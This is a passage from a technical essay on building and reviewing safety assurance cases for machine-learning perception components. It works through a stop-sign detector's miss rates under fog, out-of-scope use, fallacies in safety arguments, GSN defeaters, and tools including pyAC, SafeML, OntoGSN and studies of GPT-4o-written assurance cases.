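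Three of these requirements concern the quality of the test data: the data must be new, represent the scope, and be correctly labelled. Kläs and colleagues point out that biased collection and labelling errors threaten all three in practice, and conclude that the safety argument must include them as claims with evidence. They do not think the ALARP branch alone can cover these requirements. Reducing the flaws in a dataset until they no longer matter would usually go far beyond what is reasonably practicable, so the calculation has to account for the remaining flaws.

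Label errors are the only flaw in the test data that the formula accounts for. It has no term for the claim that the test data represent the scope, so if the developers filmed mostly on sunny days, a reviewer can reject the claim but cannot calculate how much the bound should rise. Kläs and colleagues left biased and incomplete data to future work.

### When the terms can be combined

The terms must use the same unit. The test gives a failure rate per image with a stop sign, so q must also be a share of such images. Fleet location records more naturally give a share of driving time. Suppose that vehicles spend 0.05% of their time outside the scope but meet stop signs twice as often there. Then q is about 0.1%, and the limit on r falls from 0.15% to 0.10%.

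The statistical bounds r and a each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be 99.98% unless the developers calculate each bound at a higher confidence level. Kläs and colleagues do not make this adjustment. They want the expert estimates behind q to be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. This is hard to judge because few experts have made enough forecasts to know what being wrong once in 10,000 would mean.

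The warnings help only if the rest of the system responds to them, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. The formula does not penalize false alarms, so a component that attached a warning to every image would have a violation rate of zero. The argument for the whole system must therefore show that the vehicle can act on every warning and still be usable.

### Representing the scope and staying within it

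This structure splits the premise "The test data represent operation" into two claims, that the test data represent the stated scope and that no more than a stated share of use falls outside it. Because each claim is stated as a goal, the description of the scope can be a context element that only defines a term, as Graydon recommended. In AMLAS, by contrast, the expected inputs appear only in the deployment assumptions log.

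The main evidence for the first claim is how the developers chose the images. Kläs lists several suitable methods, including simple random sampling and stratified sampling, in which developers divide the population into groups and sample from each. A stratified sample can contain extra foggy images without misrepresenting the scope if the developers weight the results. Even a perfect sample represents the streets only as they were during filming, so the argument still assumes that the mix of conditions will stay the same.

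The second claim is about future behaviour, and Kläs and colleagues accept that developers can rarely derive q from statistics alone. Enough past records can support the claim. To show with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope, an operator would need about 18,400 independent uses, all within it. Images from the same trip are not independent, so the operator would have to count trips. The argument also depends on future trips being like past ones and on the experts having thought of every way of leaving the scope.

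*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes the ODD from the region the model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a vehicle for the European market, but a snowy street in Germany is inside the stop-sign component's scope even if no test image shows snow. The share q therefore does not include the snowy street, and the error falls under the claim that the test data represent the scope.

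### A 1% target

Suppose that a component may fail in at most 1% of uses. Testing shows, at the required confidence, that it fails in at most 0.5% of uses within its scope, and 1% of uses fall outside. The bound is

0.005 · 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.01495

or about 1.5%. The component passes its tests with half the allowance to spare, yet the argument does not support its top claim.

More testing would barely help, because even a component that never failed within its scope would have a bound of 1%. The developers could instead restrict operation until at most about 0.5% of uses fall outside the scope. They could also detect out-of-scope uses, and detecting 49.5% of them, the rate Kläs and colleagues assume for satellite positioning, would be just enough.

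Despite this bound, the component would still meet the 1% failure target if it failed in no more than about half of the uses outside its scope. That is plausible if most of those uses are in France, where stop signs look much like German ones. But developers would need tests on French roads to claim this, and with those tests they could add France to the scope.

### Checks for data scientists

The people who can check test data are usually data scientists, who seldom use safety engineers' tools for writing arguments. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a framework built for data scientists. It runs in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with executable code.

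An author writes each claim in a notebook and links it to measures that could support it. A "blueprint" gives the steps and code for carrying out a measure. After running it, the data scientist writes a conclusion and records which versions of the data and model it applies to. An assessor can then read the exported notebook or rerun the code.

Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the framework on images of traffic signs. Their top claim is that quality measures during data analysis are as effective as reasonably practicable, which they divide into claims about the three qualities of test data. They work through the claim about labels. The code uses confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predictions to find those that are probably wrong. A person then checks and corrects these labels.

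The showcase demonstrates the procedure but reports no error rate. The printed conclusion has blanks where the numbers of suspicious labels and confirmed errors should be. The showcase also includes no worked check of whether the images represent the scope.

The showcase belongs to the ALARP branch, so it does not provide w for the numerical branch. After correcting the labels, developers would have to draw a fresh random sample, have other people label it, and estimate how many errors remain. Jöckel and colleagues place this kind of estimate in a separate phase of work on the data.

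If developers use the component under test to look for label errors, they will find labels that disagree with its output. They would miss the dangerous errors, in which the label and the component are wrong in the same way. A model trained separately on other data has a better chance of finding these.

### Changes inside the scope

The split into two claims does not protect an argument against changes in how often conditions such as fog occur within the scope. If both regions in the earlier fog example are in Germany, q is zero in each, so the bound stays near 3.8% while the actual miss rate rises to 9.2%.

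An author could add a term for this. If a share δ of inputs moves from some conditions to others, the failure rate can rise by at most δ. In the fog example, δ is 30%, so the bound would be 33.8%, which is correct but too high to be useful. Separate failure rates for fog and clear weather give a much better figure.

An "uncertainty wrapper" applies such separate rates during operation. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes it as a layer of software around the model that checks the vehicle's position against the scope and uses a decision tree to estimate the uncertainty of each output. Each leaf of the tree is an area of the scope with a similar level of uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023). A vehicle in fog therefore gets the rate for fog, regardless of how common fog is.

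SafeML, which Kläs and colleagues mention as a way to detect out-of-scope use, could detect the change in frequency. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) explains that SafeML measures the statistical distance between a batch of inputs and the training data. A batch with four times as much fog could exceed the threshold even if each image is familiar. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) compares a traffic-sign system with and without SafeML. The system relied on wrong classifications when it ran without SafeML, whereas with SafeML it switched to its most cautious state after an alarm, including in cases where the classification had been right. The comparison uses selected scenarios, so it does not provide a value for b.

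Changes in what a label means are harder to classify as inside or outside the scope. Kläs counts them as departures from the scope and notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. His example of a scope ends in 2016, so every use in 2017 falls outside it, q is 100%, and the bound is useless. The scope in the 2022 paper has no date, so if a new law made stop boards count as stop signs, as in the earlier example, the change would not move any input outside the scope as written.

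An author could include the current labelling rules in the definition of the scope and allow for legal changes in q, but the expected value of q would be misleading. A 1% chance of a new law adds little to it, yet every vehicle would start getting the affected cases wrong on the day the law took effect. It would be more useful to claim that somebody follows changes in traffic law and can withdraw the component in time.

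### Uptake since 2024

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) discusses the two-branch structure as an alternative to AMLAS for industrial machinery. Rasmus Adler, a co-author, also helped develop the structure. Wolny and colleagues object that AMLAS breaks a claim of "sufficient" safety into claims of "sufficient" data quality and a "sufficiently" correct model, and nobody can judge one of these without knowing the others. Numerical terms reduce this problem because the formula shows how much r must change to compensate for a higher q. The objection still applies to the claim that the data represent the scope, because that claim has no number.

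Wolny and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which structure to use and no detailed safety case for AI in machinery. Kläs and colleagues had planned to try their structure on several real applications. Wolny and colleagues now propose an open community that would build and criticise a shared example. They also suggest introducing systems in stages, with human supervisors at first, while the assumptions are tested against field data. The supervised stage would be a good time to measure q.

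### The parking system

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Radouane Bouchekir and Michell Guzman Cancimance connect a GSN argument to measured conditions. Their example is automated valet parking, where the driver leaves the car at a handover point and the car drives itself to a free space. A neural network detects obstacles and triggers the emergency brake. The car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

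They take the GSN argument from *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), which uses software to build assurance cases and update them when a system changes. They then write a confidence model for each of three solutions, which concern the data, the network's robustness and the tests, and use each confidence model as an assurance claim point.

They define the ODD by setting numerical boundaries for the conditions linked to each hazard. For example, the densest category of fog means visibility below 60 metres. These boundaries make it easier to decide whether a use is within scope than a phrase such as "severe fog" would.

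They also refine the boundaries with decision trees trained on simulations, but the published rules are inconsistent. For example, a car at 60 km/h in dry weather, with visibility of 1 km, vehicle lighting of 50 lux and a sun angle of 0.5, is outside the ODD under one rule and inside it under another. Developers would have to resolve such conflicts before estimating q.

The confidence models are Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of one thing from the probabilities of others that influence it. Experts set the initial probabilities, and developers can refine them with simulation data. During operation, the car feeds the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which returns a confidence score.

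One input to the score is a measure of how well the dataset covers relevant scenarios. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate it as the number of times relevant scenarios appear, divided by the number of data samples. A dataset in which every sample showed the same relevant scenario would get the highest possible value. The measure also does not compare how often scenarios appear in the dataset with how often they occur in use.

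Kläs and colleagues calculate a limit on failures over all uses, which a regulator can compare with a target before deployment, whereas the parking system produces a score for the present moment, which the car could use to slow down or stop. The demonstration changes the weather in the driving simulator CARLA and displays the score, but it does not compare the scores with how often the detector fails, so a score of 0.9 is not evidence of a 10% failure rate. Developers could make that comparison by measuring what share of the failures in a representative test coincide with a low score. If the car responds safely to low scores, that share would be an estimate of a, and the formula could include it.

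Neither approach updates q as the fleet operates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* updates confidence in the argument using safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in operation. In the example with the 1% target, an operator could attach an indicator to the claim that at most 1% of uses fall outside the scope. If the log recorded 150 out-of-scope uses in 10,000, the estimate of q would rise to 1.5% and the bound to about 2%. The log would include only detected departures, so the true figure could be higher.

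## Finding unstated premises and rewriting them as claims

The SMIRK argument lacks the premise that simulated images resemble real ones, and the wildfire argument lacks one about how common fires will be. Neither gap is visible in the GSN diagram, because an author can leave out a premise and still put evidence under every goal. To find a missing premise, a reviewer has to work out what each step needs and compare that with what the author wrote.

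### Fallacies that fit a missing premise

A list of common mistakes gives the reviewer somewhere to start. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), sort 33 fallacies into eight categories, for safety engineers with no training in logic. At least five of the fallacies could occur in an argument that infers the stop-sign detector's miss rate on the road from one test report:

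- Unrepresentative sample: 10% of the sign frames in the test are foggy, but 40% are on the road.
- Omission of key evidence: the argument looks complete but lacks evidence that it needs, such as weather records.
- Oversimplification: the developers tested the detector in simulated fog and never showed that it corresponds to real fog.
- Ignoring available counter-evidence: weather records show 40% fog, and the author does not address them.
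- Arguing from ignorance: the author writes that nothing suggests a difference between the road and the test, but nobody has looked. Greenwell and colleagues accept this reasoning if a sufficiently exhaustive search has found nothing.

They also advise reviewers to check that an author who follows an accepted pattern has included all the evidence it requires. This check does not help if the pattern requires no evidence for the premise, as with the expected inputs in the AMLAS deployment pattern.

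Greenwell and colleagues collected eight publicly available safety arguments to find out how common fallacies are, and two of the researchers reviewed three of the arguments. They found 29 fallacies in a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, 2 in the case for a Swiss radioactive waste store, and 14 in a preliminary study of a unified European air traffic system.

Five of the 45 fallacies were omissions of key evidence. The tallies do not include unrepresentative samples, but this is weak evidence that the mistake is rare, because the survey covers only three arguments and four of the fallacies fall under "hasty inductive generalization", a label that Greenwell and colleagues later dropped because it covered most of the others.

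The published counts also imply that only 8 of the 45 fallacies were noticed by both reviewers. This overstates their disagreement, because one reviewer stopped noting a mistake that the air traffic argument kept repeating. Still, a single reviewer is likely to miss some of the fallacies in a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues chose arguments that people without expert knowledge could follow, but a reviewer who knows nothing about the region's weather has little reason to question a 10% share of fog.

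### Defeaters and side-claims

Version 3 of the GSN standard lets a reviewer add an objection, called a defeater, to the diagram. The reviewer writes the defeater in a goal or solution and links it to its target with a dashed "Challenges" arrow. The target can be any element or any other arrow, and a cross over the target shows that the challenge has succeeded. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group connects this addition with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

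In the fog argument, the defeater is a solution that cites weather records showing 40% fog. It should challenge the arrow between the goal and the test report, because the report is correct. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that reviewers can easily mistakenly challenge valid evidence when the problem is the inference from it.

If the reviewer has no records and writes only the goal "Fog is more common in the region than in the test", the challenge stays open until somebody supports it. The operator can also dispute it, for example by showing that the vehicles will not drive in that region.

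The notation records objections but does not help anyone think of them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method goes further by requiring authors to write down what each step depends on. It is based on Claims–Arguments–Evidence, the notation that Dong and colleagues used. Each step needs a side-claim strong enough that, if it and the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true.

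For the stop-sign detector, the sub-claim is that it missed 3.8% of signs in the test, and the parent claim is that it misses at most 5% in operation. The weakest side-claim that makes this step valid is

Σ [P_use(x, y) − P_test(x, y)] · e(x, y) ≤ 1.2 percentage points

where the sum runs over frames that contain a sign. An author who has to write this down will notice that the test report provides no evidence for it. However, an author could also write "A detector that passes the test meets its requirement in operation". That makes the step valid too, but it only restates the inference, so a reviewer must still ask what would make the side-claim false.

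### What software can find

Software can do part of the search. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes automatic detection because review was manual and required expensive expertise. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (UL Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) addresses arguments claiming that developers followed the process in a standard, and notes that such arguments cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient to support the claim.

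OntoGSN, the machine-readable model of GSN, includes 58 rules that software can apply to an argument. One rule makes an element invalid if an assumption attached to it is invalid. An engineer who learns that 40% of frames are foggy can mark the assumption "Frames in operation have the same distribution as frames in T" as invalid, and the software will flag the goal. But marking the assumption as valid does not make the goal valid.

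Bueno Momčilović also lists 15 questions that engineers and auditors might put to the software, such as which of the lowest goals have no solution and which solutions are over 180 days old. One question concerns context elements and none concerns assumptions, although an auditor could write a query to list every assumption and the goals that depend on it. That list would be a good start for a review, but it would omit any premise that the argument's author put in a context element or did not write down. OntoGSN does not check what statements mean, so it cannot flag "The test data represent operation" as a premise that needs evidence.

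Language models can process the wording, and some researchers now use them to write assurance cases. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared 46 cases written by people with 217 written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They matched the elements of the two kinds of case and then compared the links between those elements.

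| Source of the cases | Human elements with a match | Agreement on links (F1, where 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 99% | 0.18 |
| Second dataset | 75% | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o reproduces the content of a case more reliably than its structure. Their figures support this less strongly than they seem to. The matching method, as published, has no minimum similarity, so it can pair elements that have little in common, and the average text similarity was only 0.04 in the first dataset and 0.11 in the second. The GPT-4o cases also had no links until Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them, so the low agreement on structure may partly reflect how they asked for the links.

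They also trained neural networks to tell the human cases from the GPT-4o cases, and the best were right about 97% of the time. Always answering "GPT-4o" would have been right for 61 of the 72 test cases, or 85%. The networks may also have learned to recognise something other than the author, such as the format, because 39 of the 46 human cases are drone safety arguments in a tree format, while all the GPT-4o cases are in GSN.

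Ikhwantri and Marijan report which element types influenced a network's decision, but not how many elements of each type the cases contain. The influence was spread over arguments, claims and goals for human cases, but concentrated in goals and strategies for GPT-4o cases. Context elements in the GPT-4o cases had mostly either high or low influence. Their description of the GSN data does not list assumptions among the element types, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-4o leaves out more premises than people do. Newer models may also behave differently.

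Another of their experiments tested whether a network could predict which elements are linked. The best network trained only on human cases ranked a real link above a false one about 86% of the time. Such a tool could find a missing link between two existing elements, but not a missing premise, because the premise is itself a missing element.

### The fog argument rewritten

The fog argument had one goal, "The detector meets its requirement", and one test report. The rewritten version below keeps the miss rates of 2% in clear weather and 20% in fog. All the figures except the 5% limit are invented.

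Context elements hold only definitions, as Graydon's rule requires:

- Clear: visibility above 200 metres.
- Foggy: visibility between 50 and 200 metres.
- Operation: driving by the fleet in region R, in visibility of at least 50 metres.
- Stop sign: any sign or board at which the law requires the vehicle to stop.
- Requirement: in every calendar month, the detector misses the sign in at most 5% of the frames that contain one, and at most half of its reports are false.

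The limits on visibility matter because "fog" alone could mean anything from haze to fog too dense to see through. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists words that authors should define in verifiable terms, including "normal" and "often", and "foggy" is similarly vague.

The top goal is "The detector meets its requirement in operation". The strategy below it, "Argument by weighting the error rates for each condition", has five sub-goals. The first is "In test set T, the detector missed 2% of clear sign frames and 20% of foggy ones, and reported a sign in 0.8% of frames without one". The test report supports this goal, which the developers can establish without knowing anything about region R. The other four sub-goals connect the test to operation.

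| Subject | Goal | Evidence | Defeater | Event that reopens the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input frequencies | In every month, at most one sixth of sign frames in operation are foggy | Ten years of visibility records; footage from the routes | Vehicles slow down in fog and so record more foggy frames | The fleet enters a new region, or a month's share exceeds one eighth |
| Label frequencies | In every month, at least one frame in 100 in operation contains a stop sign | A count of signs in footage from the routes | The footage is from suburbs, but the vehicles will mostly use motorways | The operator changes the routes |
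| Label meaning | The labels in T follow the law that applies to the vehicles | A lawyer's review of the labelling guide; a second set of annotators | Annotators ignored stop boards that the vehicles must obey | The law changes, or the fleet enters another country |
| Appearance | Within each condition, error rates in operation are no higher than in T | Test results on newly labelled frames from the region | Most foggy frames in T are near the 200-metre limit, but fog on the road is thicker | The operator fits a new camera, or a new sample gives higher error rates |

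The goal about label frequencies is there only because the requirement limits false reports. If it limited only missed signs, the author could drop this goal, since a miss rate does not depend on how many frames contain a sign. With a share π of frames containing a sign and a detection rate of at least 95%, at most half of the reports are false if

0.008 · (1 − π) ≤ 0.95 · π

This holds when π is at least 0.84%, or about one frame in 119. The goal requires one in 100, which leaves a small margin. More signs than expected would do no harm, so the author needs evidence only for the lower limit.

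The defeater about speed shows why the weather records are not enough. Suppose 10% of approaches to a stop sign are in fog, and vehicles drive at half their usual speed on those approaches. The camera then records twice as many frames on each foggy approach as on a clear one, so 20 of every 110 frames, or 18%, are foggy, and the miss rate is about 5.3%. The detector then fails its requirement even if the records are correct. With footage, the author can count foggy frames directly.

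A defeater for an older version of the argument may also be useful in the new one. The region with 40% fog defeated the link between the original goal and the test report. In the rewritten argument, it would challenge the goal about input frequencies, and the author could answer it there with records from region R.

### How much shift the claim tolerates

The limit of one sixth comes from the requirement. Let c be the miss rate in clear weather, F the miss rate in fog, L the limit and f the share of sign frames that are foggy. The detector meets the limit on missed signs if

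c + (F − c) · f ≤ L, or f ≤ (L − c) / (F − c)

With the figures from the test, this is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02), or one sixth.

"At most one sixth of sign frames are foggy" is easier to support than "10% of sign frames are foggy". If the true share is 10%, an author might observe 10 foggy approaches among 100 independent ones. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the share is then 16.4%, just under one sixth. To estimate the share to within one percentage point, the author would need about 3,500 independent approaches. The exact figure is also likely to be wrong next year, but the one-sixth limit can stay true through many changes in the weather.

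The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors who lack evidence for a goal to make it less specific or to bound it more carefully, then check whether the goals above it still hold. This often weakens the higher claims too, but not here, because the requirement does not depend on the fog share being exactly 10%. An operational profile would include more detail than the fog goal needs. A limit on use outside the tested scope can cover conditions such as snow, for which the test gives no error rate.

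The requirement and the fog goal must also cover the same period. Suppose that 40% of sign frames are foggy in each of three winter months and 5% in each of the other nine, with equal numbers of sign frames in every month. Over the whole year, 13.75% of sign frames are foggy, which is below one sixth, and the miss rate is 4.5%. In each winter month, however, the miss rate is 9.2%. These miss rates would meet a requirement set for the whole year but not one set for each month.

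The calculation so far treats the measured miss rates as exact. Suppose that the test had 500 approaches, 50 of them foggy, and that the detector either saw the sign throughout an approach or missed it throughout. It missed the sign on 10 foggy approaches and 9 clear ones, which gives the same rates of 20% and 2%. With so few approaches, the true rates could be as high as 34% and 3.8% (one-sided 97.5% limits, so that both hold with at least 95% confidence). The tolerated share of fog is then only about 4%, and the argument fails even in a region with 10% fog. With ten times as many approaches and the same measured rates, the tolerated share rises to about 12%. A larger test alone would not let an author claim the full one sixth, which would also require a detector with lower miss rates.

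The premises also have to share the 5% limit. Suppose that the law changes and stop boards, which the detector always ignores, become a share m of all sign frames. The miss rate is then

(1 − m) · (0.02 + 0.18 · f) + m

The limit allows no stop boards if f is one sixth, but m can be up to about 0.8% if f is at most one eighth. An author who calculates each tolerance separately and then claims all of them at once counts the same allowance several times. This is one reason to reopen the fog goal at one eighth rather than at one sixth.

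### More goals to review

The original argument had two elements. The rewritten one has 19, counting one solution for each item of evidence but not the defeaters. An author might object that the additions make a simple argument hard to read without removing the premise. Ten years of weather records support a claim about next year only if next year's weather is like that of the past ten. That is another distributional premise, and supporting it would require another goal.

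Every argument has to rest on some premise, and the one about future weather is less demanding than the one it replaces. It requires only that fog stay below a limit well above its usual share, whereas the original argument required conditions on the road to match the test closely. The records show how much fog's share has varied between years. If the worst month in ten years had 12% fog, the author can reasonably stop there and watch for a change. If several months came close to one sixth, the author would need a better detector or a restriction on driving in fog.

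Some evidence supports the concern about length. Greenwell and colleagues include "verbose argument" in their list of fallacies, because irrelevant material can distract a reader from a weakly supported claim. To keep their study manageable, they reviewed only the nine pages of GSN in the plan for aircraft separation. Even then, both reviewers noticed only 4 of the 29 fallacies. A reviewer with five times as many pages would probably miss more.

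This is a good reason to be selective, but not to leave out the fog goal. An increase in foggy frames from 10% to 17% would make the top claim false, and no reviewer can discover that from the original diagram. The author can also move the four goals about operation to a confidence argument and mark the link to the test report with an assurance claim point. This keeps the main diagram small, but the author has to make sure somebody reviews both parts.

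### When an assumption is enough

The GSN standard's definition of an assumption does not specify when a reviewer should accept one. From the work of Hawkins and colleagues and of Burton and Herd, we can infer three situations in which an author may leave a distributional premise as an assumption. Neither group presents them as a single test, and the conditions attached to them below are also inferences.

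An assumption is acceptable if another party supports it. Hawkins and colleagues expect this for the only assumption in AMLAS, and Burton and Herd expect it for their assumption about the operating environment. For example, the detector's developers cannot show that the vehicles will stop when visibility falls below 50 metres, but the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle can. The vehicle engineers' safety case should contain the same statement as a supported goal, which the developers can cite as an away goal. Version 3 of the standard also has an "away assumption", which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes as repeating an assumption from another module. If the developers assume that the vehicles will stop and the vehicle engineers only repeat the assumption, neither safety case contains evidence for it.

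An author can also assume a premise if the conclusion barely depends on it, a test that Hawkins and colleagues apply to gaps in knowledge in their 2011 paper. Suppose that the detector misses 2.5% of signs in glare and 2% in other clear weather. In a region with 10% fog, the overall miss rate is at most 4.25% even if there is glare in every clear frame, so the author can assume almost any frequency of glare. The author needs the error rate for each condition to do this, because the overall figure of 3.8% doesn't show whether glare matters.

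In the last situation, evidence can come only from use, and Burton and Herd suggest starting with a restricted system. For example, a new region may have no weather station, so the author cannot yet support the fog goal. The operator can first keep the vehicles off the road in fog, and the author can limit the top goal to clear weather, where the miss rate is 2%. Without that limit, the author could excuse any missing evidence by promising to collect it in use. Visibility sensors on the vehicles then record how often there is fog. After a full year, the author can use this log to support the fog goal, and can check the 20% miss rate with a separate test on foggy frames from the region. The safety case should say who will review the assumption and when.

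Some premises meet none of these conditions. The Swiss waste store is supposed to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. Its safety case assumes that people who might disturb it will have today's technology or something moderately better. No other organisation can supply evidence for this, the conclusion may depend on it, and nobody can run a long enough trial. Greenwell and colleagues find it hard to see how the safety case could have avoided the assumption, though they note that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis worthless. Such a premise belongs in an assumption element, where the regulator can see it and decide whether to accept the risk.
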